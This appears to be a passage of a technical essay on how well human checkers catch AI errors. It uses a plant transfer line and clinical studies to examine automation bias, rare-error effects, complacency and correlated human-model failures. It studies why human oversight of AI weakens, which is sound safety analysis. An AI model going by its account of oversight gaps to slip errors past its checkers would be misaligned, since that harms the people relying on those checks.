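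A meta-analysis of overall performance usually treats rejecting a correct recommendation and accepting a wrong one as equally bad, so it does not measure safety. At the transfer line, the first mistake delays a shipment and the second causes an accident. A human check could therefore lower overall accuracy and still make the plant much safer.

### When the model is more accurate than its checker

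That last point matters more as models improve. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that asks questions and orders tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

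The study compared the system with generalists, although specialists often handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. The study also compared the system with doctors rather than measuring how well doctors check it. But the gap between the system and the doctors is large enough to raise the question of how much a doctor's veto would help.

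Suppose the system diagnoses 100 of the hardest cases and gets 83 right. Physicians review all 100, recognise half of the 17 errors, and replace them with the right diagnosis 36 per cent of the time. They would correct about three:

17 × 0.5 × 0.36 ≈ 3

If doctors also overturned more than 3 of the 83 right diagnoses, or about 4 per cent, their review would make the results worse. In the radiology experiment, doctors departed from the model's right diagnoses between 6 and 25 per cent of the time. The assumed 36 per cent is also probably too high, since the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be harder than average for doctors too.

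Experiments that let doctors use a stronger model suggest the same thing. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model alone scored 92 per cent on diagnostic cases, while doctors scored 76 per cent with access to it and 74 per cent without. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, the model alone also did better than every group of radiologists.

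Even a poor checker can reduce risk on the transfer line, because an operator who refuses a transfer leaves the valve shut, which is safe whether or not the model was right. This holds as long as the plant can tolerate the delays and the operator cannot force a transfer against the model's warning. In diagnosis, there is a serious argument for removing the human check once the model is more accurate than the checker, because a doctor who rejects one diagnosis usually has to choose another, which may be wrong.

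Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the particular errors that matter. A model could judge pressures and flow rates far better than any operator and still miss an open drain valve if it has no data about the valve. An operator who can see the valve would easily catch that error, despite being less accurate overall. Whether the operator has information the model lacks therefore matters more than which of them scores higher on a test.

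### What these figures would mean at the transfer line

To meet its target with a shut-off that has a factor of 10, the plant needs a miss probability of no more than 0.1. None of the experiments described here demonstrates one that low. At 25 per cent, the plant would expect

1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 accidents a year

or two and a half times its target. At 80 per cent, it would expect 0.08, which is hardly better than having no human check.

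The plant's operators could catch wrong recommendations more or less often than these figures suggest. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and a valve position is much easier to verify than a cancer diagnosis. But the operators would see one wrong recommendation in every 1,000, while participants in the mammography and radiology experiments saw one in a fifth to a third of cases, which may have kept them suspicious.

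The table below lists the miss probabilities that the studies support, with the risk-reduction factor each would give if it held in practice. The studies define a miss in different ways, and a wrong final answer may be a mistake the person would have made without any advice.

| Study | People and advice | What counts as a miss | Miss probability | Risk-reduction factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
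| *Black Box Warning* | Clinicians with a false electrocardiogram reading | Accepted the reading | 25% | 4 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists, little or no explanation | Matched the wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 3.3–4 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists, step-by-step explanation | Matched the wrong diagnosis | 30% | 3.3 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists, ranked list | Matched the wrong diagnosis | 63–80% | 1.3–1.6 |
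| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Very experienced mammogram readers | Gave a wrong rating | 55% | 1.8 |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Inexperienced mammogram readers | Gave a wrong rating | 80% | 1.2 |
| *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* | Doctors with a list that omitted the right diagnosis | Gave a wrong diagnosis | 69% (61% without the list) | 1.4 |
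| Berger and colleagues | People in ten datasets who were right at first | Switched to the wrong advice | 20%, and higher if it included people who were wrong at first | Less than 5 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People classifying birds | Gave a wrong answer | At most 37% | At least 2.7 |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Physicians with errors in three of six cases | The score mixes flawed and clean cases | None | None |

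## Does attention last when errors are rare?

Wrong recommendations would be much rarer at the transfer line than in the experiments with doctors. Three effects could make operators more likely to miss them, and discussions of human oversight often treat the three as one. The vigilance decrement means people detect less the longer they keep watch. The prevalence effect means people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Complacency means people check a system less often because it seems reliable. These effects have different causes, and a workplace can be prone to one but hardly affected by another.

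### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more signals as a patrol went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. In his Clock Test, a hand moved round a dial in regular steps, and observers watched for two hours for an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

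*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in attention. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about why attention declines. Overload theories hold that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. In support, *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which performance fell further when the task also required people to hold information in memory. Underload theories hold that the task is so undemanding that people respond automatically and their minds wander. A third account combines the two, holding that people gradually lose control over where their attention goes, although attention itself does not run out. *A vigilance decrement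 comes along with an executive control decrement* tested this account and found that vigilance and executive control declined together.

Even without tiredness or boredom, observers may report fewer signals over time because they expect too many at first and then learn how rare they are. In signal detection terms, they raise their threshold, while their sensitivity may stay the same. Researchers have argued since 1963 over whether the threshold or the sensitivity changes. The question is hard to settle because most observers give so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall. A higher threshold then shows up only as missed signals and looks like a loss of sensitivity. A 2021 experiment designed to avoid this problem found a higher threshold, lower sensitivity and more moments of complete inattention. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) point out in *Advances in vigilance research* that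 the decline is among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, even though its explanation remains open.

The decline in attention is much less consistent among experts doing their real jobs. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not change over up to 200 consecutive cases, which took most readers more than two hours. The specialists also became faster and raised fewer false alarms, recalling 4.7 per cent of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.2 per cent by the 200th case. But a similar Norwegian study found that cancer detection fell by about 5 per cent over the first 100 cases.

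Airport screeners show much the same pattern. European rules limit them to 20 minutes of continuous viewing. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) tested this limit in a simulated task and found no decline over 60 minutes, with or without breaks. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field study at an airport. According to a summary by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, screeners who worked for up to an hour and chose their own breaks found as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. But when bags came quickly, detection fell the longer screeners worked.

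The most likely reason for the difference is that Mackworth's signal disappeared whether or not anyone had seen it, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. The transfer-line recommendation also stays on the screen, and each crew sees only about four a week, so the vigilance decrement is a weak objection to this check. It matters more where the system acts by itself and a person has to watch for when to intervene, or where a person has to give many approvals in a row. For example, people who supervise AI coding agents block fewer actions as a session goes on. Night shifts could make any decline worse, since *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that lack of sleep seems to aggravate it.

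### The prevalence effect

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes this result from the older vigilance experiments, which used brief signals, because the images stayed in view until the searcher moved on.

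When targets become rare, people want more evidence before they report one, and they give up the search sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The threshold for reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

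Expertise made no significant difference in that analysis. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran the best test in real work, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. In that session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

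The comparison is imperfect because the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But the radiologists did better in the laboratory, where no patient depended on them and they read for about three hours, so neither low motivation nor time on task is a good explanation for the misses in the clinic. The signal detection formulas give a slightly less clear result than the meta-analysis. The threshold rose as expected, from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic, but sensitivity also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. With only 50 cases of each kind, the fall in sensitivity could be due to chance.

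Other professionals are susceptible too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence from US airport security officers and describes the effect as stubborn. In the simulated baggage task, Buser and colleagues found that rarer targets shifted the screeners' threshold even though an hour of work did not reduce their performance. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions among either radiologists or novices, possibly because its task was easy. Reading "open" or "closed" on a valve indicator is also easy, at least once the operator has decided to look.

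Telling operators after each decision whether they were right may increase the threshold shift, although it could also help them learn which recommendations to doubt. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that gave feedback after every image, presumably because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even became more willing to report a target as it grew rarer. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the shift for jobs where people seldom learn the outcome.

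The transfer line is not such a job, because each time an operator approves a transfer and nothing goes wrong, the operator in effect gets feedback that approving was correct. Dangerous recommendations there are also rarer than the targets in most of the experiments, which typically appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of images. The threshold shift grew as targets became rarer, so the operators could do worse than the participants, but few studies have tested rates below 1 per cent.

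### Complacency

A person can also miss an error because they are busy with another task and trust the automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation with three tasks. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions and sometimes missed them. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching malfunctions the system had missed. When monitoring for malfunctions was the only task, people did it very well, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

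An earlier report from the same group, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes a similar experiment with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The system caught 14 of them at its high setting and nine at its low one, and a green "OK" light stayed on when the system missed a malfunction. People whose system alternated between the two settings were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the missed malfunctions. Those whose system stayed at one setting did much worse, with no significant difference between the high and low settings.

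This last result separates complacency from the prevalence effect, because people failed to find malfunctions even when the system missed seven every ten minutes. Their neglect also does not look like a sensible decision to spend less time on a nearly perfect machine. Some of it may have come from the instructions, however. The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel, but also to supervise the automation because it was not completely reliable.

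Complacency does not seem to be simply mind wandering. In an experiment reported in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, 16 people supervised an automated system, and their minds wandered about as much when it was reliable as when it was not.

Experts are prone to both complacency and automation bias, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, although most of the evidence comes from simulators. In real work, investigators tend to infer complacency after an accident, as the NTSB did with the Uber test car.

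If steady performance makes people stop checking, a visible failure should make them start again. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides tentative evidence that it does, but only briefly. Participants oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained a defect that nothing on the screen revealed. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's result did not correct that confidence.

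A control-room operator also handles other alarms, telephone calls and shipments, and the model's reliability hardly varies from week to week. Complacency and the prevalence effect are therefore the most concerning of the three effects for the transfer line.

### What a better model does to the credit

Both problems could become worse as the model improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) sets out the basic relationship for a person who either corrects an AI's error or accepts it:

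Share of wrong outputs that take effect = model's error rate × miss probability

Suppose a supplier improves its model so that it is wrong once in 1,000 times instead of once in 100. Because operators now see so few errors, they miss 60 per cent of them, up from 20 per cent.

| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's error rate | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Miss probability | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Wrong outputs that take effect | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
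| Risk-reduction factor of the human check | 5 | 1.7 |

The model now makes a tenth as many errors, but the risk has fallen by a factor of only 3.3. The human check has lost two-thirds of its effectiveness, even though the staff, screen and procedure have not changed.

These figures are invented, but signal detection theory predicts something very close to them. An operator with a sensitivity of 2 might miss 20 per cent of wrong recommendations and needlessly override 12 per cent of right ones. If errors became ten times rarer, the best threshold for overriding would require evidence about ten times as strong. An operator who adopted that threshold, and cared as much about accidents and delays as before, would miss 62 per cent of wrong recommendations and override only 1 per cent of right ones. Their sensitivity would be unchanged, and the extra misses would come from adapting to a better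 model.

Real people probably adapt less than this. In the mammography study, cancers were fifty times rarer in the clinic than in the laboratory, but the share missed rose only from 12 to 30 per cent. If the share of errors the operators missed rose from 20 to 30 per cent, the risk would fall by a factor of 6.7 and the check's factor would drop from 5 to 3.3. This loss is much milder, but a company that still claimed a factor of 5 would be wrong.

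In this example the better model always makes the plant safer, because misses cannot rise above 100 per cent, which is five times where they started. A plant with an excellent check has more to lose. If its operators missed only 1 per cent of the old model's errors and 20 per cent of the new one's, the share of wrong outputs that take effect would double:

Old model: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

New model: 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002

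Managers could pay operators for good results to keep them alert, but this also becomes harder. With the old model, an operator who caught 80 per cent of errors raised the share of right outcomes from 99 to 99.8 per cent. With the new one, catching the same share of errors raises it from 99.9 to 99.98 per cent. A bonus for right outcomes would have to be ten times as large to reward the operator equally for checking. Building on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying highly accurate output can therefore cost more than verifying poorer output, and that even motivated supervisors can check only a limited amount.

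Now suppose the transfer line had used the old model, with ten dangerous recommendations a year, and had measured a miss probability of 0.2. The new model makes one dangerous recommendation a year, and the shut-off still has a factor of 10. The company's estimate of the accident frequency depends on what it assumes about its operators:

| Assumption about the operators | Expected accidents a year with the new model |
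| --- | --- |
| They still miss 20 per cent | 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| They now miss 60 per cent | 1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| They get no credit | 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

If the true miss probability is 0.6, carrying over the old figure understates the accident frequency by a factor of three. Credit for the operators measured with one version of a model does not carry over to a better one. The company can still claim credit for the model's own improvement if it has measured that improvement. Even with no credit for the operators, the expected frequency is half the 0.2 accidents a year under the old model.

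A new measurement taken right after the upgrade could also mislead. Each crew used to get about two dangerous recommendations a year and would now get one every five years, so they could take a long time to learn from experience how rare errors had become. An early test would partly measure habits they had formed with the old model. Their expectations could also change suddenly if the supplier announced a tenfold improvement, whether or not the claim was true for this plant. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this problem and finds that workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect their effort, and so whether a better AI improves the joint result. The company would therefore have to keep measuring for as long as it claimed the credit, for example with seeded errors, which would also make wrong recommendations less rare.

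## Are the person's errors independent of the model's?

Testers can seed errors and measure how often operators miss them. A safety claim depends on how often operators miss the model's own errors, and that rate can be very different. Operators will miss a larger share of the model's own errors than of the seeded ones if the model goes wrong mainly on transfers that also confuse operators, or if its advice leads them to dismiss their doubts.

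### When two error rates can be multiplied

Suppose a model is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and operators generally overlook one dangerous state in ten. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.0001, or one recommendation in 10,000 that is wrong and takes effect. This estimate is correct only if operators overlook dangerous states at the same rate when the model is wrong as when it is right.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when errors are not independent. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions will not all fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee allowed for some inputs being hard for every team. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adapts their reasoning to a pair in which one party makes errors and the other checks for them.

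For each situation x, let b(x) be the chance that the model is wrong, and t(x) the chance that the person misses the error if there is one. The chance that an error gets through in that situation is b(x) × t(x). Averaged over all the situations that the plant meets, this becomes

Escape probability = (average of b × average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for the model also tend to be hard for the person, zero if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, and negative if situations that are hard for the model tend to be easier for the person.

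Suppose a tenth of transfers use an unusual arrangement of valves, and the model makes most of its errors on those transfers.

| | Unusual transfers (10%) | Routine transfers (90%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the model is wrong | 0.0091 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of a miss, if unusual transfers also confuse the operators | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a miss, if operators take special care over unusual transfers | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

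If unusual transfers confuse the operators, the escape probability is

(0.1 × 0.0091 × 0.55) + (0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0005

If the operators miss half of the model's errors, the escape probability is five times the product of the model's error rate and the operators' average miss rate, and their risk-reduction factor is 2. If they take special care over unusual transfers, the escape probability is about 0.00002 and the factor is about 50. The average rates are the same in both cases, so an average miss rate of 0.1 is compatible with either factor.

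There is good evidence that the covariance can be large even between people who never communicate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 programs that people wrote separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

A recommendation can also raise t directly. An operator who would have noticed the open drain valve without advice may miss it after reading "safe". An analyst who measured t with no advice on the screen would then have too low a figure, and allowing for the covariance would not correct it.

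### The coincident-failure ratio

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a single number for how far a checker and a model fail together:

Coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the model's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors planted independently of the model

A ratio of 1 means the errors are independent, and a higher ratio means the checker is worse at catching the model's errors than other errors. In the example above, the ratio is about 5 if unusual transfers confuse the operators and about 0.2 if the operators take special care with them.

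To estimate the ratio, testers assemble cases with known errors, some made by the model and some planted, along with matching cases without errors. They then count what the checker misses. The paper recommends estimating a separate ratio for each kind of error, with a confidence interval, because a checker can be independent of the model on one kind and not on another. It also recommends measuring again whenever the model changes.

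The transfer-line model makes only one dangerous error a year, so the plant's engineers would have to run it on stored or simulated data to collect enough of them. Suppose they find 20, and the operators miss 10 of these and 4 of 40 planted errors. The ratio of the two miss rates is 5, but with so few errors its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 14.

The ratio also depends on which errors the testers plant. If they plant obvious ones, it will be high even when the operators and the model have nothing in common. The miss rate on the model's own errors is the one that matters for the safety claim. The miss rate on planted errors is much easier to measure, and the ratio shows how misleading it would be to use that rate instead.

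The paper proposes the ratio for software security and reports no new measurements. It predicts that a reviewer's ratio will be higher if they see the machine's verdict before recording their own.

### What makes a person and a model fail together

Human-reliability analysts have studied a similar problem for decades, because a nuclear plant's safety often depends on several human actions in a row. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), which concerns a simplified method for estimating human error, identifies the main link between failures as a misunderstanding that persists from one action to the next. It notes that this is likely when several actions depend on a diagnosis from the same plant indications. A person and a model can come to share a misunderstanding in at least four ways.

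*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes a customer who gives a tax firm a wrong but believable record of expenses. The firm cannot detect the error, however careful its staff are. But if the customer also prepares a return separately, the two sets of arithmetic mistakes are independent. A checker's errors can therefore be completely dependent on another person's when they come from shared data, yet independent when they come from arithmetic.

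A stuck level gauge that feeds both the model and the operator's screen can mislead both. If the gauge causes a fifth of the model's dangerous errors and operators miss those, they can reduce dangerous errors by a factor of at most 5, even if they catch all the others.

An operator who sees the model's answer first may repeat its error. Whaley and Kelly draw on a psychological theory that people fit new information into the explanation they already have, and look for another only when the information differs enough from it. A recommendation of "safe" gives the operator an explanation before they have looked at anything, so if an indicator then shows an open drain valve, they may assume the indicator is faulty. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code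 was secure.

Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence between people with similar training. By the same reasoning, operators who learned the job by watching the model's recommendations would probably pick up some of its mistakes. Dependence can also arise when a model is trained on operators' past confirmations, because it would learn to approve whatever they tended to approve.

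The person and the model can make the same errors because they share an idea of what is normal. If a pressure reading has drifted slowly for years without an accident, the drift is part of both the model's training data and the crew's experience, so neither is likely to treat it as a warning. Similarly, if the written definition of a "safe" transfer omits a hazard, both are likely to miss it. Whaley and Kelly warn that an organisation's culture can link the failures of different crews, even over long periods, so a second crew does not guarantee independence.

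According to Whaley and Kelly, new information breaks the link if it changes the person's understanding. A colleague who can see the drain valve itself may supply such information, but looking at the same screen a second time usually does not.

They also think analysts assume dependence too readily. For whole actions, as opposed to single button presses, they treat independence as the normal case and ask for a compelling reason to depart from it. But their examples of such reasons include misleading feedback, a situation that resembles one the operator has often experienced, and a situation that triggers a well-practised response. A wrong "safe" from the model fits all three, because it looks like hundreds of correct ones and the operator usually responds by confirming.

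### The five levels of dependence in THERP

Swain and Guttmann's handbook describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which provides equations for adjusting an error probability when an earlier task has failed. The equations cover two tasks by one person, or one person checking another's work. Applying them to a person who checks a model extends them beyond these cases and treats the model's wrong recommendation as the earlier failure.

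Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five equations have the same form:

Miss probability after a model error = d + (1 − d) × k

Here k is the nominal miss probability, which applies if the person's failures are independent of the model's, and d is the degree of dependence. It is as if the person automatically repeats the model's mistake in a proportion d of cases and checks as well as usual in the rest. The table gives the results for k = 0.1.

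| Dependence | d | Equation | Miss probability if k = 0.1 | Risk-reduction factor | Highest possible factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | k | 0.1 | 10 | No limit |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 20 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 7 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column follows from the general formula. Since k is at least zero, the miss probability is at least d, and the factor is at most 1 ÷ d. Better training and more careful staff reduce k, but under high dependence even a person who never missed an independent error would only halve the risk.

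With a shut-off that has a factor of 10, the transfer line needs operators who miss no more than one in ten of the model's errors. Under low dependence, they could meet this limit if their nominal miss probability were about 0.05. Under moderate dependence, they would miss at least 14 per cent of the errors, however low their nominal miss probability. Without the shut-off, the plant would need a factor of 100 from the operators, which is possible only at zero dependence.

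### Choosing a level

In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) tell analysts to consider first whether the dependence between two failures is zero or complete. It is zero if the failures are unrelated and complete if one makes the other inevitable. Otherwise the analyst judges which extreme is closer, and chooses moderate dependence if neither clearly is. Swain and Guttmann add that dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time, place or function, and that an analyst in doubt should choose the higher level. They describe zero dependence between a worker and a checker as "most unusual".

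Bell and Swain work through a case in which two operators deal with a small leak of reactor coolant. One works at the control panels. The other spends most of the time on the telephone, directing a colleague elsewhere in the plant, and so relies largely on the first to do the panel work correctly. Bell and Swain assume high dependence and judge that the second operator would catch about half of the first one's errors. If the first operator has a 0.02 chance of omitting a step, the chance that the omission also goes uncorrected is

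0.02 × (1 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.0102

A second qualified operator in the same room therefore earns a factor of only about 2.

These guidelines give no clear answer for the transfer line. The operator checks the recommendation immediately, at the same screen and for the same purpose, which suggests high dependence. But a person and a model differ in training and habits, which suggests lower dependence. An analyst could defend low, moderate or high dependence, and the resulting factors would range from 6.9 to 1.8.

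### How well founded the levels are

Swain and Guttmann called their figures "interim values". They had considered a logarithmic scale, but it made joint failures look implausibly rare. They had also used a scale that divided the range into roughly equal quarters, but rejected it because even low dependence made joint failures far more likely than zero dependence did. The highest possible factors on that scale would have been about 4, 2 and 1.3, instead of 20, 7 and 2.

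Yang and Park say that the values had no documented technical basis. This is slightly harsh, since the handbook gives reasons for preferring them, but those reasons are based on which answers seemed believable, not on measurements of dependence. Analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. In IDHEAS, a newer NRC method, analysts instead assess how the failure of one action changes the context of later ones.

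Yang and Park have begun to estimate d from experiments. They used records of students raising a reactor's power from 2 to 50 per cent on a simplified nuclear simulator. For pairs of steps in the procedure, they counted how often a student who failed the earlier step also failed the later one. The eight estimates they list range from 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's 14 per cent for moderate dependence.

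These estimates are very uncertain, because each comes from only 12 to 16 trials. For the lowest estimate, about five students failed the earlier step and one of them also failed the later step. The estimate would have been zero if that student had succeeded, and about 40 per cent if one more had failed. One of the two estimates of 100 per cent comes from a single student. The list is also likely to make dependence look too strong, because every pair on it had at least one student who failed both steps.

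The estimates also depend on k, the nominal failure rate. Yang and Park set it at 0.001, a standard value from SPAR-H, because earlier mistakes might already have affected the failure rates they observed. But the students failed some steps far more often than that. In one pair of steps with an estimated dependence of 53 per cent, about a third of the students failed the later step overall. Using that rate as k would lower the estimate to 30 per cent.

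Yang and Park describe their analysis as preliminary. It also concerns two steps performed by the same person, so it cannot provide a value of d for someone who checks a model. It does give reason to doubt that a few fixed levels describe dependence well. In a further analysis, estimated dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two steps used different areas of the control display. This weakly suggests that a separate indicator for the operator could help.

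### The argument that people and models fail differently

There is reason to expect less dependence between the errors of a person and a model than between those of two people, because a model, unlike a person, learns from millions of data points and does not get tired at the end of a night shift. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that small image changes designed to fool one model often fool others almost completely, while they affect people much less, and only under severe time pressure. But these changes are deliberate attacks, and people and models may well both err on ordinary cases with poor or ambiguous data.

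*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* uses the difference to argue that even a mediocre AI system can make a laboratory much safer. It multiplies the two miss rates, as in the earlier example, where a person and an AI system together missed 8 per cent of hazards. If the person misses 20 per cent and a better system misses 30 per cent, together they miss 6 per cent. For a tired person who misses 50 per cent, adding the same system cuts the figure to 15 per cent.

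The THERP equations provide a rough test of how much these gains depend on independence. Suppose the person misses 20 per cent of hazards, and the AI system is likelier to miss those than others:

| Dependence | AI misses a hazard that the person missed | Both miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 30% | 6% |
| Low | 34% | 6.7% |
| Moderate | 40% | 8% |
| High | 65% | 13% |
| Complete | 100% | 20% |

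Even when the person's and the model's errors are highly dependent, the two together miss fewer hazards than the person alone. The paper's general conclusion therefore still holds, although the gain shrinks by half.

The benefit is less robust to a change in the person's behaviour. The calculation assumes people search as carefully as they did before they had the AI system, and the prescribing experiment described earlier suggests they may not. If the person in this example began to miss 40 per cent of hazards because they expected the system to find them, the pair would miss 12 per cent even with independent errors. If the person missed two-thirds, the benefit would disappear.

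The paper supports its case with a clinical study in which AI assistance reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. The improvement is substantial, but it does not show that the clinicians' errors were independent of the AI's. That would require knowing how often the AI was wrong by itself. If the clinicians' own error rate stayed at 22 per cent, more than half of their errors went uncorrected.

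The paper acknowledges that errors become correlated, and most dangerous, when people defer to the AI uncritically. It argues that this is largely avoidable if the AI audits a person's work. At the transfer line, however, the model decides first and the person audits its decision.

### Working alone and confirming a recommendation

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models how much the order of work could matter. The setting is safety engineering itself, where engineers now use AI to help list the ways in which a product could cause harm. In the main example, an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the safety issues and an AI system finds 65 per cent. If their misses were independent, together they would find about 95 per cent:

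1 − (0.15 × 0.35) ≈ 0.95

Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from the AI's list will find far fewer of the issues missing from it, for four reasons:

- The list defines what counts as a hazard, so only 80 per cent of the possibilities remain easy to think of.
- Checking the listed items takes up 70 per cent of the engineer's effort, leaving 30 per cent for finding new ones.
- Engineers doubt findings that the AI did not make, and keep only 70 per cent of them.
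- Managers see how fast the AI works and cut the time for the analysis to 60 per cent.

Multiplying these effects by the engineer's usual 85 per cent gives

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.09

The engineer therefore finds only 9 per cent of the issues that the AI missed. Together they find 68 per cent of all issues, fewer than the engineer finds alone. The engineer's miss rate has risen from 15 to 91 per cent, a coincident-failure ratio of about 6.

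Siddique chose these percentages for illustration and did not measure them. Some are probably too pessimistic. For example, the calculation assumes that an engineer with 30 per cent of the usual effort finds 30 per cent as many new issues, but people tend to find the easiest ones first. A simpler test, which does not depend on the four percentages, is whether an engineer who starts from the AI's list finds at least 57 per cent of what the AI missed. The engineer has to find that many to match one working alone, since 65 + (0.57 × 35) is about 85. It would take an experiment to find out whether engineers can do that.

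In the model, results are much better when people analyse the product before seeing the AI's list. Three engineers and the AI find 88 per cent of the issues if they work separately and then combine their lists. The main limit is an assumed set of blind spots that hides 12 per cent of the issues from everyone, so adding more engineers would hardly help.

A study that tests doctors and a model separately can show whether they fail on the same cases. But it doesn't measure how the model's answer influences the doctors, so it can't show how often they would catch the model's errors after reading its answer.

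The experiment with AI-generated lists of diagnoses, described earlier, helps separate the effect of hard cases from the effect of the advice because it compared doctors with and without the list. Hard cases probably caused most of the errors there, rather than the list's influence. The advice probably had much more influence in the mammography experiment, because the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong and did not pick the cases a model would find hard.

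The plant could make the same comparison by giving operators stored cases that the model wrongly classified as "safe", showing its recommendation to some operators and hiding it from others. If operators missed 30 per cent of the cases with the recommendation hidden and 50 per cent with it visible, only the 50 per cent figure could support a claim about the check as the plant uses it. The 30 per cent figure would show what operators might achieve without the recommendation's influence. Reducing misses further would require better information or easier cases.

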